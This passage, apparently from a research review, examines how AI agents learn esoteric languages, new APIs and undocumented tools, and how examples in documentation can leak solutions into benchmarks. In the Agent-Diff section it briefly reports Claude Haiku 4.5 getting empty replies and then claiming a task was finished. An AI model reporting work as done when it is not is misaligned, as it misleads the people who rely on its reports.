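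The esoteric languages separate strong agents from weak ones. All six agents scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which agents repair real Python projects, but their averages on the esoteric languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Haiku 4.5 trailed Opus 4.6 by about six points on SWE-bench Verified and by 62 points on the esoteric languages.

### Python scripts that write Brainfuck

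Opus 4.6 first tried to add two integers with a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program that it had written directly, but the program failed the hidden tests. Without being prompted to, Opus then wrote a Python script that generated a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program, which passed. Sharma and colleagues call this technique metaprogramming.

Anyone writing Brainfuck by hand has to remember what each cell holds and where the pointer is, and one missing `>` ruins everything that follows. A Python script like this can keep that information in named variables. Calling a function such as `go(5)` might check the current position and write however many `>` or `<` signs it takes to reach cell 5. Other functions can write the code for copying a number or printing it in decimal. Once these work, the agent can reuse them in the next problem.

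The agent still has to learn Brainfuck to do this, because each function must produce correct code, which Python doesn't check. But once it gets a few building blocks right, it can solve the rest of the problem in Python. This is like translating the commands of the fictional Tholl into those of a `deque`, except that the agent has to work out the equivalents itself.

To find out how much the scripts mattered, Sharma and colleagues forbade them. GPT-5.4 then solved 29 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. Befunge-98 scores also dropped sharply. The ban took away the agents' shell, the command line through which they run other programs. Part of the drop could therefore come from losing other useful things, such as scripts for checking a program on many inputs at once.

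The models did not need Python in particular. GPT-5.4 solved 77 Brainfuck problems when it had to write its scripts in JavaScript and 79 when it had to use Rust. Opus 4.6 solved 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to teach the technique to weaker agents. They gave some agents written advice to write a script, build reusable parts, test them, and fix the script instead of the Brainfuck. Others got the same advice and a small library of working code, taken mostly from Opus 4.6's sessions. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each agent solved.

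| Agent | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini evidently could use the technique but could not write the functions it needs. The library contained no complete solutions, but it had functions for arithmetic and for printing decimal numbers, and it came from sessions in which agents had solved the same problems. Sonnet's 64 is therefore weaker evidence of learning Brainfuck than the 64 that Opus reached without help.

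Haiku 4.5 gained almost nothing even from the working code, and running more tests didn't help it either. Sharma and colleagues varied the limit on runs per problem from three to unlimited. Opus 4.6 improved as the limit rose, but Haiku stayed near the bottom throughout, perhaps because it couldn't work out from the error messages what to change.

### Why GPT-5.4 did so much worse in May

The two studies allow a rough comparison of GPT-5.4's Brainfuck results under different conditions. It solved 2 of the 80 problems with one answer and no feedback, and 5 when it could correct its program up to five times. As an agent, it solved 29 when writing Brainfuck directly and 79 when using scripts. Most of the gain came from the scripts, but the rise from 5 to 29 without them was also large.

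These steps don't isolate single causes. Besides being able to run more tests, the June agents had a different reference card, with ready-made patterns for copying and adding cells and warnings about common mistakes. They could also learn from earlier problems in the session.

A limit on response length may also have lowered GPT-5.4's scores in May. Sharma and Chopra allowed 32,000 tokens (fragments of text) per response so that long programs would fit. But a reasoning model such as GPT-5.4 works through a problem at length before answering, and providers usually count that work towards the limit. The model could therefore run out of tokens and fail even if it understood the language well.

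Sharma and Chopra do not report how often models reached the token limit, and their error figures don't settle whether it caused many of the failures or very few. A Brainfuck program that stops halfway will often have an unmatched open bracket, which is a compile error, and only 15–20% of GPT-5.4's results in Brainfuck were compile errors. However, a model might also use up its tokens before it starts writing the program. Its answer would then be empty, and an empty Brainfuck program is valid, so it would run, print nothing and be counted as a logic error.

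The June agents had the same 32,000-token limit, but it applied to each turn, and they could take as many turns as they needed. They did not have to write out every symbol, because a short Python script can generate a very long Brainfuck program.

Scripts might also explain the jump in Whitespace from zero to 100%, since a script can write spaces and tabs without adding any English words. In an appendix to the June study, Sharma and colleagues say that a script has to generate Whitespace programs because ordinary editing corrupts them. But on the study's web page, they report that agents solve Whitespace without a script and that the ban barely affected them.

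### Rare or difficult?

Brainfuck is difficult to program in as well as rare. Urban Müller created it so that he could write the smallest possible compiler, not to be easy to use. A model's low score could therefore reflect either the difficulty of the language or its rarity in the training data.

Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone does not reduce scores to single digits, since models can do very difficult things. They point to Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and to an agent that addressed 13 of 700 mathematical conjectures listed as open. Models also program well in Rust, which is less common than Python but far more common than Brainfuck.

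This isn't convincing. Thirteen out of 700 is less than 2% on a set of very difficult problems. The Olympiad results come from specialised systems and involve a different kind of difficulty. Someone who can find an elegant proof may still make a mistake somewhere in 24,500 bytes of code made up of plus signs and arrows.

Sharma and Chopra also argue that the documentation is sufficient, because one of them used it to write working solutions to most of the problems. But that author could test the solutions with an interpreter, unlike a model that had to answer in one go. The agents in the June study worked in conditions closer to the author's, and GPT-5.4 succeeded there too. One of the printed solutions is also doubtful, because it sets a Shakespeare character's value with the line "You are 72.", which the June study's reference card gives as an example of invalid code. Sharma and Chopra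 did not measure how well people in general do on the benchmark.

If rarity were the main cause, scores should fall as languages get rarer. The next table orders the languages by number of tagged GitHub projects and shows the averages for the six agents, calculated from the June results.

| Language | Tagged projects | Best score without tools, May | Average of six agents, June |
|---|---|---|---|
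| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 35.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 83.5% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 47.5% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 48.1% |

The agents did not do consistently better in the more common languages. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the five, and they did worst in it. GitHub tags are a crude measure of how much of a language a model has seen, because many developers don't use them and training data includes much besides GitHub. Even so, the design of a language clearly matters a great deal among languages this rare. Python, with 684,596 tagged projects, is both easier and more common than all five, so comparing it with Brainfuck cannot show which advantage matters more.

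Researchers can keep the difficulty roughly constant by altering a language or library that models already know. In *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation*, Patel and colleagues replaced the names of existing VisProg functions with random strings. GPT-4, given written descriptions of the functions, dropped from 52.5% to 47.8% on questions about images. GPT-3.5 dropped much further, from 42.2% to 24.0%, on a task that involved labelling objects. The paper also includes a test with Isabelle, a relatively uncommon language for formal proofs, and reports that GPT-4 has a "non-trivial capability" to learn a new language from the prompt. Both models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that unfamiliar names need not lower a capable model's score by much.

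Thimmaiah and colleagues found far larger drops with their altered version of C, but familiar meanings interfere much more there than in Brainfuck. Neither experiment uses a language that is new to the model and has no familiar counterpart.

Sharma and Chopra accept that their results cannot prove that rarity is the cause. They write that researchers would need to use a synthetic language of matched complexity and vary how much of it a model sees in training. For example, researchers could invent two equally difficult languages, train one copy of a model on many programs in the first and another copy on many in the second, and test both copies on both languages. If each copy did better in the language it was trained on, the difference would be due to exposure, not difficulty.

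A cheaper experiment would test models on an easy invented language. If they did well using only its documentation, unfamiliarity could not explain their failures in Brainfuck. Minipy is the closest to such a language among those tested so far, and a score of 51% before the extra examples suggests that models can manage a rare language fairly well. But Minipy is close to Python, so a model may already know most of it.

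The first planned update of EsoLang-Bench, due on 1 November 2026, will not show whether models score poorly because the languages are unfamiliar or because they are hard to use. Sharma and Chopra have promised at least 40 new private problems and possibly another language, with Malbolge, INTERCAL and Piet as candidates. All three are also esoteric, so a low score in any of them would have the same two possible explanations. The private collection may also come to include newly created languages. These would rule out prior exposure, but they would help test the effect of difficulty only if some of them were easy to use.

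## Can the documentation give the solution away?

Documentation can give the solution away by containing the pattern of the answer, which is called solution leakage. In one study of real Python libraries, the documentation contained the exact line of code that the model had to write. In other tests it contains something close to the answer, so a correct solution may show only that the model can copy and adjust it. Testing the model without the documentation does not reveal leakage, because copying and learning both depend on the documentation.

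### Leaks in a Tholl manual

Suppose the manual for Tholl, the fictional ring of records, includes one usage example. In it, the ring holds A, B, C and D with A on top, and `turn 1` followed by `lift` fetches B, the second record. A task then requires the third record. The model can get the answer, `turn 2` followed by `lift`, by changing one number in the example, without knowing what happens to the other records.

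The manual has no example of moving a record, so the model has to work out how to move C between A and B. One solution is `turn 2`, `lift`, `turn 2`, `seat`. The first two commands take C out and leave D on top, followed by A and B. Since `seat` puts a record on top, just ahead of the record that was there before, B has to be on top when C goes back in. B is now two places after D, so the model needs a second `turn 2`. The model has to keep track of how the ring has changed and use a command that the example leaves out. Moving C is therefore a far task, while fetching the third record is a near task because it is close to an example in the manual.

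Usage examples are the most obvious channel for leaks, but a manual has others:

- Telling names. If `lift` were called `remove_top_record`, a model would hardly need the manual.
- Parameter descriptions. The note "to reach record k, set n to k − 1" solves every fetching task at once.
- Error texts. An agent that calls `lift` on an empty ring might get the message "Ring is empty, call `seat` first", which names its next step.
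- Notes on failures. Suppose a researcher disables `turn` to find out whether an agent can fetch C without it. It can, by lifting A, B and C and then seating B and A again. If the manual has a troubleshooting page with that recipe, the agent only has to read it.

Any useful manual contains some of the solution, so leakage is a matter of degree and depends on how much the model still has to work out after reading the manual.

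### NovelAPIBench: which part of the documentation does the work?

*NovelAPIBench* is the most detailed attempt described here to measure what each part of the documentation contributes. It has 1,670 tasks on 856 new or recently changed functions from 20 real Python libraries. Each task is a short program with a gap for the model to fill. To pass, the finished program must run without errors and call the target function the same way as the reference solution.

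The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model from 2024 with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It had one attempt at each task.

| Documentation in the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Name only | 20.4% |
| Signature (name and arguments) | 43.0% |
| Description of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
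| Signature and description | 46.9% |
| Signature and source code | 58.1% |
| Signature and usage examples | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.4% |

The 3.2% for the description alone can't be fairly compared with the results for examples and source code, because those include the function's name, while the description and the task text both left it out. A model can't call a function without knowing its name, and only 14.0% of the answers in this condition contained a call to it. It is fairer to compare the signature plus the description (46.9%) with the signature alone (43.0%). The description adds about four percentage points to the signature, while examples add 26.5.

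Larger models do not seem to benefit more from a written description. On tasks common to three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, the gain from adding a description to the signature shrank from 3.3 points for the smallest model to 0.3 for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. Examples added 24 to 28 points at every size.

One function printed in full in *NovelAPIBench*, `kaiser_sinc_filter1d`, suggests why examples help so much. It builds a filter for audio signals. One of its usage examples calls it with a cutoff of 0.25, a half-width of 0.02 and a size of 101. The easy task for this function requires the same cutoff and size but a half-width of 0.05, so only one number has changed, as with Tholl's third record.

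The hard task for the same function is to build a program that filters several recordings and reduces their sampling rate. The reference solution is much longer than the example, but two of its lines, which reshape the filter and work out the padding, appear word for word in the example.

The tasks resemble the usage examples because of how they were written and selected. GPT-5 mini wrote the examples first, and they were in its prompt when it wrote the tasks. The researchers then kept only the tasks that GPT-5 mini could solve with the full documentation, examples included, which also favoured tasks like the examples.

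### What happened with fresh examples

To check for this problem, the researchers had GPT-5 mini write a second set of examples, which played no part in writing or selecting the tasks, and reran 1,617 of the tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's pass rate fell from 67.8% to 61.0% with examples alone and from 70.9% to 65.5% with the full documentation.

They also measured how closely the examples resembled the solutions. They cut each reference solution into runs of four consecutive tokens and calculated the share of those runs that also occurred in an example. The average fell from 0.28 with the original examples to 0.19 with the fresh ones. The share of tasks in which at least one example used exactly the same named arguments as the solution fell from 85.3% to 68.2%.

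Less overlap and lower scores are consistent with leakage but don't prove it. A new example may omit an argument that the task needs, so the model could fail because it lacks that information or because it has no pattern to copy. Researchers could separate these causes by looking at tasks where the old and new examples use the same arguments but different surrounding code. If the pass rate also fell on those tasks, copying would be the more likely explanation.

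The drop of about seven points doesn't measure all the leakage either. The same model wrote the fresh examples from the same instructions, so many of them are still close to the tasks. However, the model in *NovelAPIBench* solved 44.5% of these 1,617 tasks when given only the signature, and copied examples cannot explain that result. Descriptive names probably account for part of it.

### Changed functions, bypassed functions and fine-tuning

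Of the 856 functions in *NovelAPIBench*, 168 are older functions with a changed signature. For these, examples had a much smaller advantage over signatures than they did for entirely new functions. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 58.8% of the tasks with changed functions when given the signature, 61.2% when given examples and 71.4% when given both. For new functions, the figures were 39.6%, 68.5% and 69.1%. In all six models tested, adding the signature to the examples helped more with changed functions than with new ones.

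An example shows one correct call, but not what has changed since the model's training. In the altered version of Tholl, for instance, every `lift` reverses the direction of `turn`, but `turn 1`, `lift` returns B under both the old and new rules. A model that knew the old Tholl would learn nothing about the reversal from that example and would need the written rule.

With fresh examples, the result for changed functions was even worse, with examples alone scoring 8.0 points below the signature alone. The instructions for writing these tasks called for the updated interface, and the original examples may have shown the new arguments more often than the fresh ones because the tasks were based on the original examples. If so, leakage had made examples seem more informative about changes than they are.

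Models also fail some tasks because they write their own replacement for the target function instead of using it. On a subset of 348 tasks with full documentation, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did this 6.9% of the time. Across the six models, the rate ran from 1.0% to 12.1%. These answers count as failures even if the replacement works. That is reasonable in a test of using new functions, but it means the score depends partly on whether a model uses the function, as well as whether it can.

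The researchers used those 348 tasks to test fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of material. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on tasks for some functions and tested it on others. In the most successful method, each training prompt contained documentation for two irrelevant functions and usually for the right one as well. The pass rate with full documentation rose from 71.3% to 85.3%. Without documentation it was 1.7%, so the model had become better at using what was in the prompt but had not learned the new functions.

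It is unclear how general that improvement is. The model wrote its own replacement on only one task, down from 24, so part of what it learned was to call the function in the manual. GPT-5 mini also wrote the training tasks by the same method as the test tasks, starting from usage examples, so a model that had only become better at adjusting a nearby example would also have improved.

In all these experiments, the researchers put the right documentation in the prompt. When a search program picked five passages instead, the pass rate with all parts of the documentation available dropped from 71.4% to 51.0%. The search often missed the right function, but the model also did worse on tasks where the search found it. A leaked answer helps only if the model notices it among the other material.

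The six models in *NovelAPIBench* date from 2024 or 2025, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. None of them could run a program and correct it, as coding agents now routinely do. The results are therefore good evidence about which parts of documentation small models use, but much weaker evidence about current agents.

### Tasks cut out of the manual

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, used tasks whose solutions appeared in full in the documentation. They chose 1,017 functions from Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy, four real libraries that are less common than pandas but not obscure. For each function, they took a code example from the official documentation, deleted the line that called the function, and had a model restore it from the surrounding code and the expected output.

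In most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the documentation in the prompt still contained the full example, including the line deleted from the task. For instance, the example for `ivy.add` creates the lists 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 and adds them, and the task was to add the same two lists. Chen and colleagues did this on purpose, to find the upper limit of how much documentation can help.

They report that example code helps more than descriptions or lists of parameters. With the right documentation page in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved between 79% and 90% of the tasks, depending on the library, and between 56% and 84% when the example was removed from the page. But the example was itself the solution to the task, so this comparison is weak evidence about examples in general. No model managed to use `ewm_std`, a Polars function with eight parameters, even though the prompt contained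 a correct call to it.

Chen and colleagues then ran a better test on 133 Ivy functions whose documentation has more than one example. This time the example in the prompt differed from the task.

| Model | No documentation | Page with a different example | Same page without the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.6% | 78.9% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6% | 69.2% | 79.7% |
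| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.9% | 85.0% | 83.5% |

Four of the five models did better without the example. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved only one more task, a difference too small to be meaningful, but the two weakest models solved 14 and 16 more. They had been copying patterns from the example that didn't fit the task. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the only model trained to reason at length before answering, did slightly better with the example, and in its reasoning it adapted the example to the task.

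One task required a call with the padding option "SAME", but the only example showed "VALID". Qwen2.5-Coder-32B copied "VALID" and failed. With four more examples in the prompt, two for each option, it chose correctly.

These results seem to contradict *NovelAPIBench*, where even fresh examples clearly helped. The difference may lie in the libraries. Ivy's functions imitate those of PyTorch and TensorFlow, two of the most widely used machine-learning libraries, so a model can often work out the correct call from a short description and what it already knows. It therefore needs examples less, and a misleading one can still hurt its performance.

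### New functions in a familiar service

The tests so far give a model one chance to fill a gap in a program. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) tested agents that send requests to a service, read the replies and continue. They built working copies of four real services' APIs (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and ran nine models, most from 2025, on 224 office tasks. The agents worked with no documentation, with documentation for the service they needed, or with documentation for all four.

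The right documentation raised the share of tasks completed in full by 7.0 percentage points. A second score, which gives partial credit and more weight to tasks with more requirements, rose by 2.4 points, too little to be sure of any effect. Most of these APIs have been public for years, so the models had probably learned a good deal about them in training.

Box created a natural experiment in July 2025 when it added new API functions for organising content into shared hubs, after training had ended for most of the nine models. Documentation raised the weighted score by 19.0 points on the 13 tasks that involve hubs and by 3.4 points on the other 35 Box tasks. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but Pysklo and colleagues put the 95% interval for the hub gain at 9.8 to 30.8 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

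The agents evidently learned something from the documentation, possibly including part of the solution. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to gather research files into a hub. Without documentation, it tried Collections, a different Box feature, got empty replies, and reported that it had finished. With documentation, it created the hub with `POST /hubs`, searched for the folder, listed the files and added them through an address ending in `manage_items`.

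Those names make the functions' purpose almost explicit, so the documentation supplied the hardest step, knowing that the API has functions for hubs. The agent still had to find the files and put the steps in order, which makes the task more like moving C in Tholl than fetching the third record. But Pysklo and colleagues added or removed the documentation as a whole, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of names, parameter descriptions and sample requests.

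Agents with no documentation still averaged 54.1 on the Hub tasks, compared with 73.1 on the other Box tasks. They could try requests and read the replies, so they probably worked out some of what was in the manual from guessable names and error messages.

### Grammar or example sentences?

Translation can also test what a manual contributes. Kalamang, a real language of Indonesian Papua, has very little written text, but linguists have described it in a 500-page grammar. In an earlier study, Tanzer and colleagues put this book in the prompt and found that models could then translate between Kalamang and English to some extent, which looked like learning a language from its rules.

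Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, split the book into two files, one with the Kalamang sentences and words that came with translations and the other with the grammatical explanations. They gave each file separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in characters and words.

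| In the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| No material | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The translated examples make up less than a fifth of the text, but the model translated into English as well with them alone as with the whole book. When translating from English, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book. That gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues laid out the example sentences neatly with a word-by-word analysis of each. They conclude that nearly all the benefit came from the examples, and they found no evidence that the model could use the explanations for translation.

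The example sentences may have served more as a dictionary than as patterns to copy. The word list alone, without sentences or grammar, beat the explanations in both directions. Aycock and colleagues also found that scores closely followed the share of the test vocabulary that appeared in the prompt.

If so, testing the explanations alone is unfair in the same way as testing a description without the function's name, because nobody can translate with rules if the words are missing. A fairer test would supply the same vocabulary every time and then add the explanations. In the study's closest comparison, both prompts include a word list, and the prompt with the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the one with the sentences when translating into Kalamang and 4.9 points higher into English. These sentences lacked the word-by-word analysis that the book includes, so the explanations may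 not have caused the gain, but the case against them is weaker than the conclusion suggests.

Other studies found little benefit from grammar. In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a case study of Manchu, selected excerpts from grammar books improved translation only slightly, compared with a dictionary and example sentences. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites further work in which grammatical information did not improve translations and step-by-step reasoning made them worse.

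How the rules are written may matter. Aycock and colleagues replaced the prose with a list of the language's features, such as word order. With that list and the examples, Gemini got up to 3 points better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) mentions a 2025 method that turned grammar rules into executable code and achieved strong results. However, experts had to annotate the rules by hand.

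### People learn from examples too

One reply is that people also rely on examples, so it would be odd to hold a model to a stricter standard than a professional programmer. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that programmers rely heavily on code examples when they learn an API, can write correct code by copying and adapting them, and struggle when no example matches what they want to do. Aycock and colleagues cite education studies in which people learned to solve problems more efficiently from worked examples with explanations than by discovering the method on their own.

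This is a good argument for putting examples in documentation. A company that wants an agent to use its software should include as many good examples as it can, and it needn't care whether the agent copies them. The argument is less convincing as a defence of the test. A model, like a student, can solve a problem that repeats a worked example with new numbers without understanding the method, so a tester needs a different kind of problem to find out whether it does.

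Copying an example isn't trivial, either. Extra worked examples made little measurable difference when models wrote programs in esoteric languages, and the models Chen and colleagues tested sometimes failed even when they were given the answer. A model that finds the right example, identifies how the task differs and changes the right part has done something useful. The question is how much a task can differ from the example before the model fails.

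### Tests that control for leakage

Researchers can leave out the examples. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) did so with pairs of invented languages in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*. A program made up all the words, such as "rutsal" in one language and "bodnodfuwtad" in the other. The prompt contained only a grammar and a sentence to translate.

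The grammar consists of paired rules, which Petty and colleagues illustrate with English and Japanese. One rule pairs a verb followed by its object in English with an object followed by its verb in Japanese. Others pair "I" with "watashi wa", "the box" with "hako wo" and "open" with "akemasu". A reader can use these rules to turn "I open the box" into "watashi wa hako wo akemasu" without having seen a translated sentence.

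OpenAI's GPT-5 was almost perfect on the shortest sentences and the smallest grammars, which had a few dozen rules. Its accuracy dropped sharply as the grammars grew towards the several thousand rules that a human language would need. It fell less steeply as the sentences got longer. Differences in word order between the two languages had no significant effect. Most of the models' errors were in vocabulary. They picked the wrong word, made one up or left the original in place.

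Petty and colleagues present this as evidence against the conclusion of Aycock and colleagues, and it does show that a model can apply written rules without an example sentence to copy. But the two studies differ in more than the examples. The invented grammars list every word and use a compact notation familiar from computer science, so they are much easier to apply than a linguist's prose about Kalamang. GPT-5 is also a newer and stronger model than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Finally, the invented languages are new mostly on the surface, since their noun phrases, verbs and clauses resemble those of languages the models know.

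Even without examples, names and parameter descriptions can contain the answer, as the 20.4% that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B achieved from names alone suggests. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* had already compared five versions of the documentation, from the bare name to the full text. With an invented tool, researchers can make the names meaningless too, but this makes the tool somewhat less realistic.

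A second approach keeps the examples but makes them independent of the tasks. The fresh examples in *NovelAPIBench* partly did this, but one model wrote everything. It would be better to have one group write the examples and another write the tasks, with neither seeing the other's work. The researchers could then report separate pass rates for tasks with high and low overlap with the examples. Recorded demonstrations of a tool need the same care, because they can contain the pattern of the answer just as easily as written examples.

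The third approach is to set tasks that are very different from every example. *NovelAPIBench*, which groups tasks by difficulty, gives a hint of the effect. With full documentation, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 86.0% of the easy tasks, 66.9% of the medium ones and 44.4% of the hard ones. The advantage of examples over signatures shrank from 29.8 points on easy tasks to 14.2 on hard ones. This would fit with easy tasks being closer to the examples than hard ones. But a typical hard task also requires 15 lines of code, compared with three for an easy one, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

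Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the manual and keeping the task the same. In Tholl, the task would always be to move C between A and B. One manual would include an example of moving a record, in which `turn 1`, `lift`, `turn 1`, `seat` puts B between C and D. The other would only show how to fetch a record. Because the task's difficulty wouldn't change, the difference between the two pass rates would measure how much the similar example helps. The pass rate with the second manual would measure how well the model does without such an example.

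An example can also test whether a model copies, as the "VALID" example did by accident. Suppose a manual describes two options, its only example uses the first, and the task needs the second. A model that writes the first option has probably copied the example. In Ivy, a model that writes the second option, "SAME", might have read the description or might remember the word from TensorFlow, which has the same two options. If the tool were invented and its option names meaningless, the model could find the right one only by reading the description or guessing.

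## Can agents learn a tool whose documentation is thin or missing?

The best models of 2026 can learn to use ordinary computer functions without documentation if they are allowed many calls. In ScrambleToolBench, three models identified enough unlabelled functions to finish every series of tasks. They became much less efficient when the functions changed names partway through. In another test, a model wrote its own descriptions of unfamiliar tools and got some of them backwards.

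Removing a tool's documentation also removes clues, such as usage examples that a model could copy. If the names are meaningless and the parameters have no descriptions, the model has to learn how the tool works by calling it. The test then becomes one of exploration, where the agent has to choose informative calls, record what it learns and apply it to the task. The most informative call may bring it no closer to the answer. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) treats exploration as a separate activity from solving a task, since agents normally aim every action at the task's reward.

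Suppose an agent receives Tholl, the fictional ring of records, with no manual and with meaningless names for its three commands. It tries the command that is really `lift` on a ring with A on top and B next, and gets A. The command might read the top record or remove it. A second call returns A if the command reads the record and B if it removes it. Altered Tholl, in which every `lift` reverses the direction of `turn`, takes more exploration. The reversal only shows when a `turn` follows a `lift`, so an agent that tries `turn` once and then `lift` once won't discover it.

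### Eight unlabelled functions

Some ways of exploring are much faster than others. Suppose an agent has eight unlabelled functions, one of which decodes a secret message while the other seven return it unchanged. If the agent tries them one at a time, it needs up to seven calls to identify the decoder, and 4.4 on average.

The agent can do better if a single action can pass the message through several functions in a row. It first tries four of the eight functions. If the message comes out decoded, the decoder is one of those four; otherwise it is one of the other four. The agent then tests two of the remaining four, and finally one of the remaining two. This always takes three actions, because each one halves the possibilities. With 1,024 functions, halving would take 10 actions, while trying each in turn would take about 500 on average.

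*ECHO* (2026), a paper on training agents to seek information, gives a general formula for the share of candidates a yes-or-no question eliminates on average. If the answer is "yes" for a fraction p of equally likely candidates, that share is 2p(1 − p). Testing one function out of eight eliminates about 22%, and testing four together eliminates 50%, the maximum. When some candidates are likelier than others, the agent should split the probability in half, not the number of candidates. If one function has a 50% chance of being the decoder, testing it alone is as good a first step as any.

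An agent can halve the number of candidates only if one action can test several of them together and the wrong ones don't interfere with the result. If each action runs a single function and its result reveals nothing about the others, the agent has to try them one at a time.

When an agent tests an undocumented tool, its choice of input matters. Suppose an unlabelled function takes two numbers, and the agent knows that it either adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides, raises to a power, or returns the remainder, the larger number or the smaller one. Calling it with 2 and 2 could leave the agent in doubt, because adding, multiplying and raising to a power all give 4. With 7 and 3, all eight possibilities give different results, so one call is enough.

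Language models often choose poorly in games where they must decide what to find out. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand and Pepe, 2025) compared models with 42 people in a cooperative version of Battleship, where one player asks questions about the hidden ships before shooting. Many of the models struggled to ask informative questions. Methods that steered them towards better questions helped, and also raised accuracy in the game Guess Who? by 28 to 42 percentage points. An agent can also stop exploring too early. *Failing to Explore* (2026) tests for this with tasks where a model can easily find a mediocre solution at the start and settle for it.

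### Ordinary functions under meaningless names

ScrambleToolBench, which Toh and colleagues published in August 2026, renames 28 existing functions for running and inspecting a computer, such as listing a folder, reading a file or checking a network connection. The functions run in a simulated system.

At the start of each episode, a program gives every function a random name, such as `fn_3d8a`, and the agent sees only a shuffled list of these names. If it calls a function with the wrong arguments, an error message gives the number and types of arguments required but names them only `arg_0` and so on. The labels in the results and the two words for success and failure are also meaningless. Because only the labels are new, the agent can still recognise a function from the content of its results, such as a list of running programs.

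An episode has five consecutive tasks, each of which needs four of the functions. In one task, the agent finds the database program behind a network connection and looks up the computer's internal name in that program's settings. The agent is allowed up to 100 actions per task. An agent that knew all the function names would need five actions, four to call the functions and one to submit the answer.

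Toh and colleagues ran 20 episodes under each condition, first with the original names, then with scrambled ones, and then with three complications:

- Drift: between tasks, a quarter of the functions (7 of the 28) exchange names.
- Random failures: each valid call has a 15% chance of returning a timeout message instead of a result.
- Time limit: in some tasks, a certain call starts a countdown, and the agent has to finish within ten steps or start again with new values.

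The table shows the percentage of episodes in which a model solved all five tasks.

| Model | Original names | Scrambled names | With drift | With random failures | With time limit | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 90 | 85 | 65 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
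| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95 | 55 | 25 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| *Average of all 15 models* | *93* | *32* | *23* | *26* | *19* | *3* |

The eight models left out of the table never completed more than 5% of the episodes once the names were scrambled.

Toh and colleagues emphasise the fall in the average from 93% to 3%. Two thirds of that fall comes from scrambling the names, which didn't lower the top three models' scores. The 3% also understates how well the strong models did under the hardest condition, because an episode counts as failed if any of its five tasks fails. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed a quarter of those episodes but solved an average of 4.05 of the five tasks.

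GPT-5.4's 10% on ScrambleToolBench is the most surprising score, because the same model solved 319 of 320 problems in esoteric languages when it worked as an agent with a reference card and an interpreter. In every ScrambleToolBench episode it failed, it quit before running out of actions. When Toh and colleagues set Gemini 3.1 Pro to reason less, it completed only 55% of the scrambled episodes and quit the other nine. The scores therefore depend on persistence as well as on the ability to learn a tool.

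Random failures hurt the top models little. A timeout message makes the cause fairly obvious, and Toh and colleagues didn't count failed calls towards the 100-call limit. Claude Sonnet 5 immediately retried the failed call 72% of the time, while GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, never did. Retrying after a timeout is a familiar response, so this is weak evidence about whether agents can learn new tools.

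Drift was harder to recognise. Qwen 3.6 27B had used `fn_fc40` to search files, but the name was then reassigned to a different function, which returned an empty list. The model kept calling it with new search patterns, reasoning that the file's name might end in a number.

To see whether better notes would help, Toh and colleagues gave four models a written memory that stayed in the prompt throughout. It held the model's conclusions about each function and its recipes for solving tasks, and the model could edit it as it worked. With all three complications, Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate rose from 20% (4 episodes) to 50% (10 episodes). The average gain across the four models was 9 percentage points. Notes can also go out of date, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 called functions by their old names slightly more often with the memory than without it.

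### A shortcut that agents didn't find

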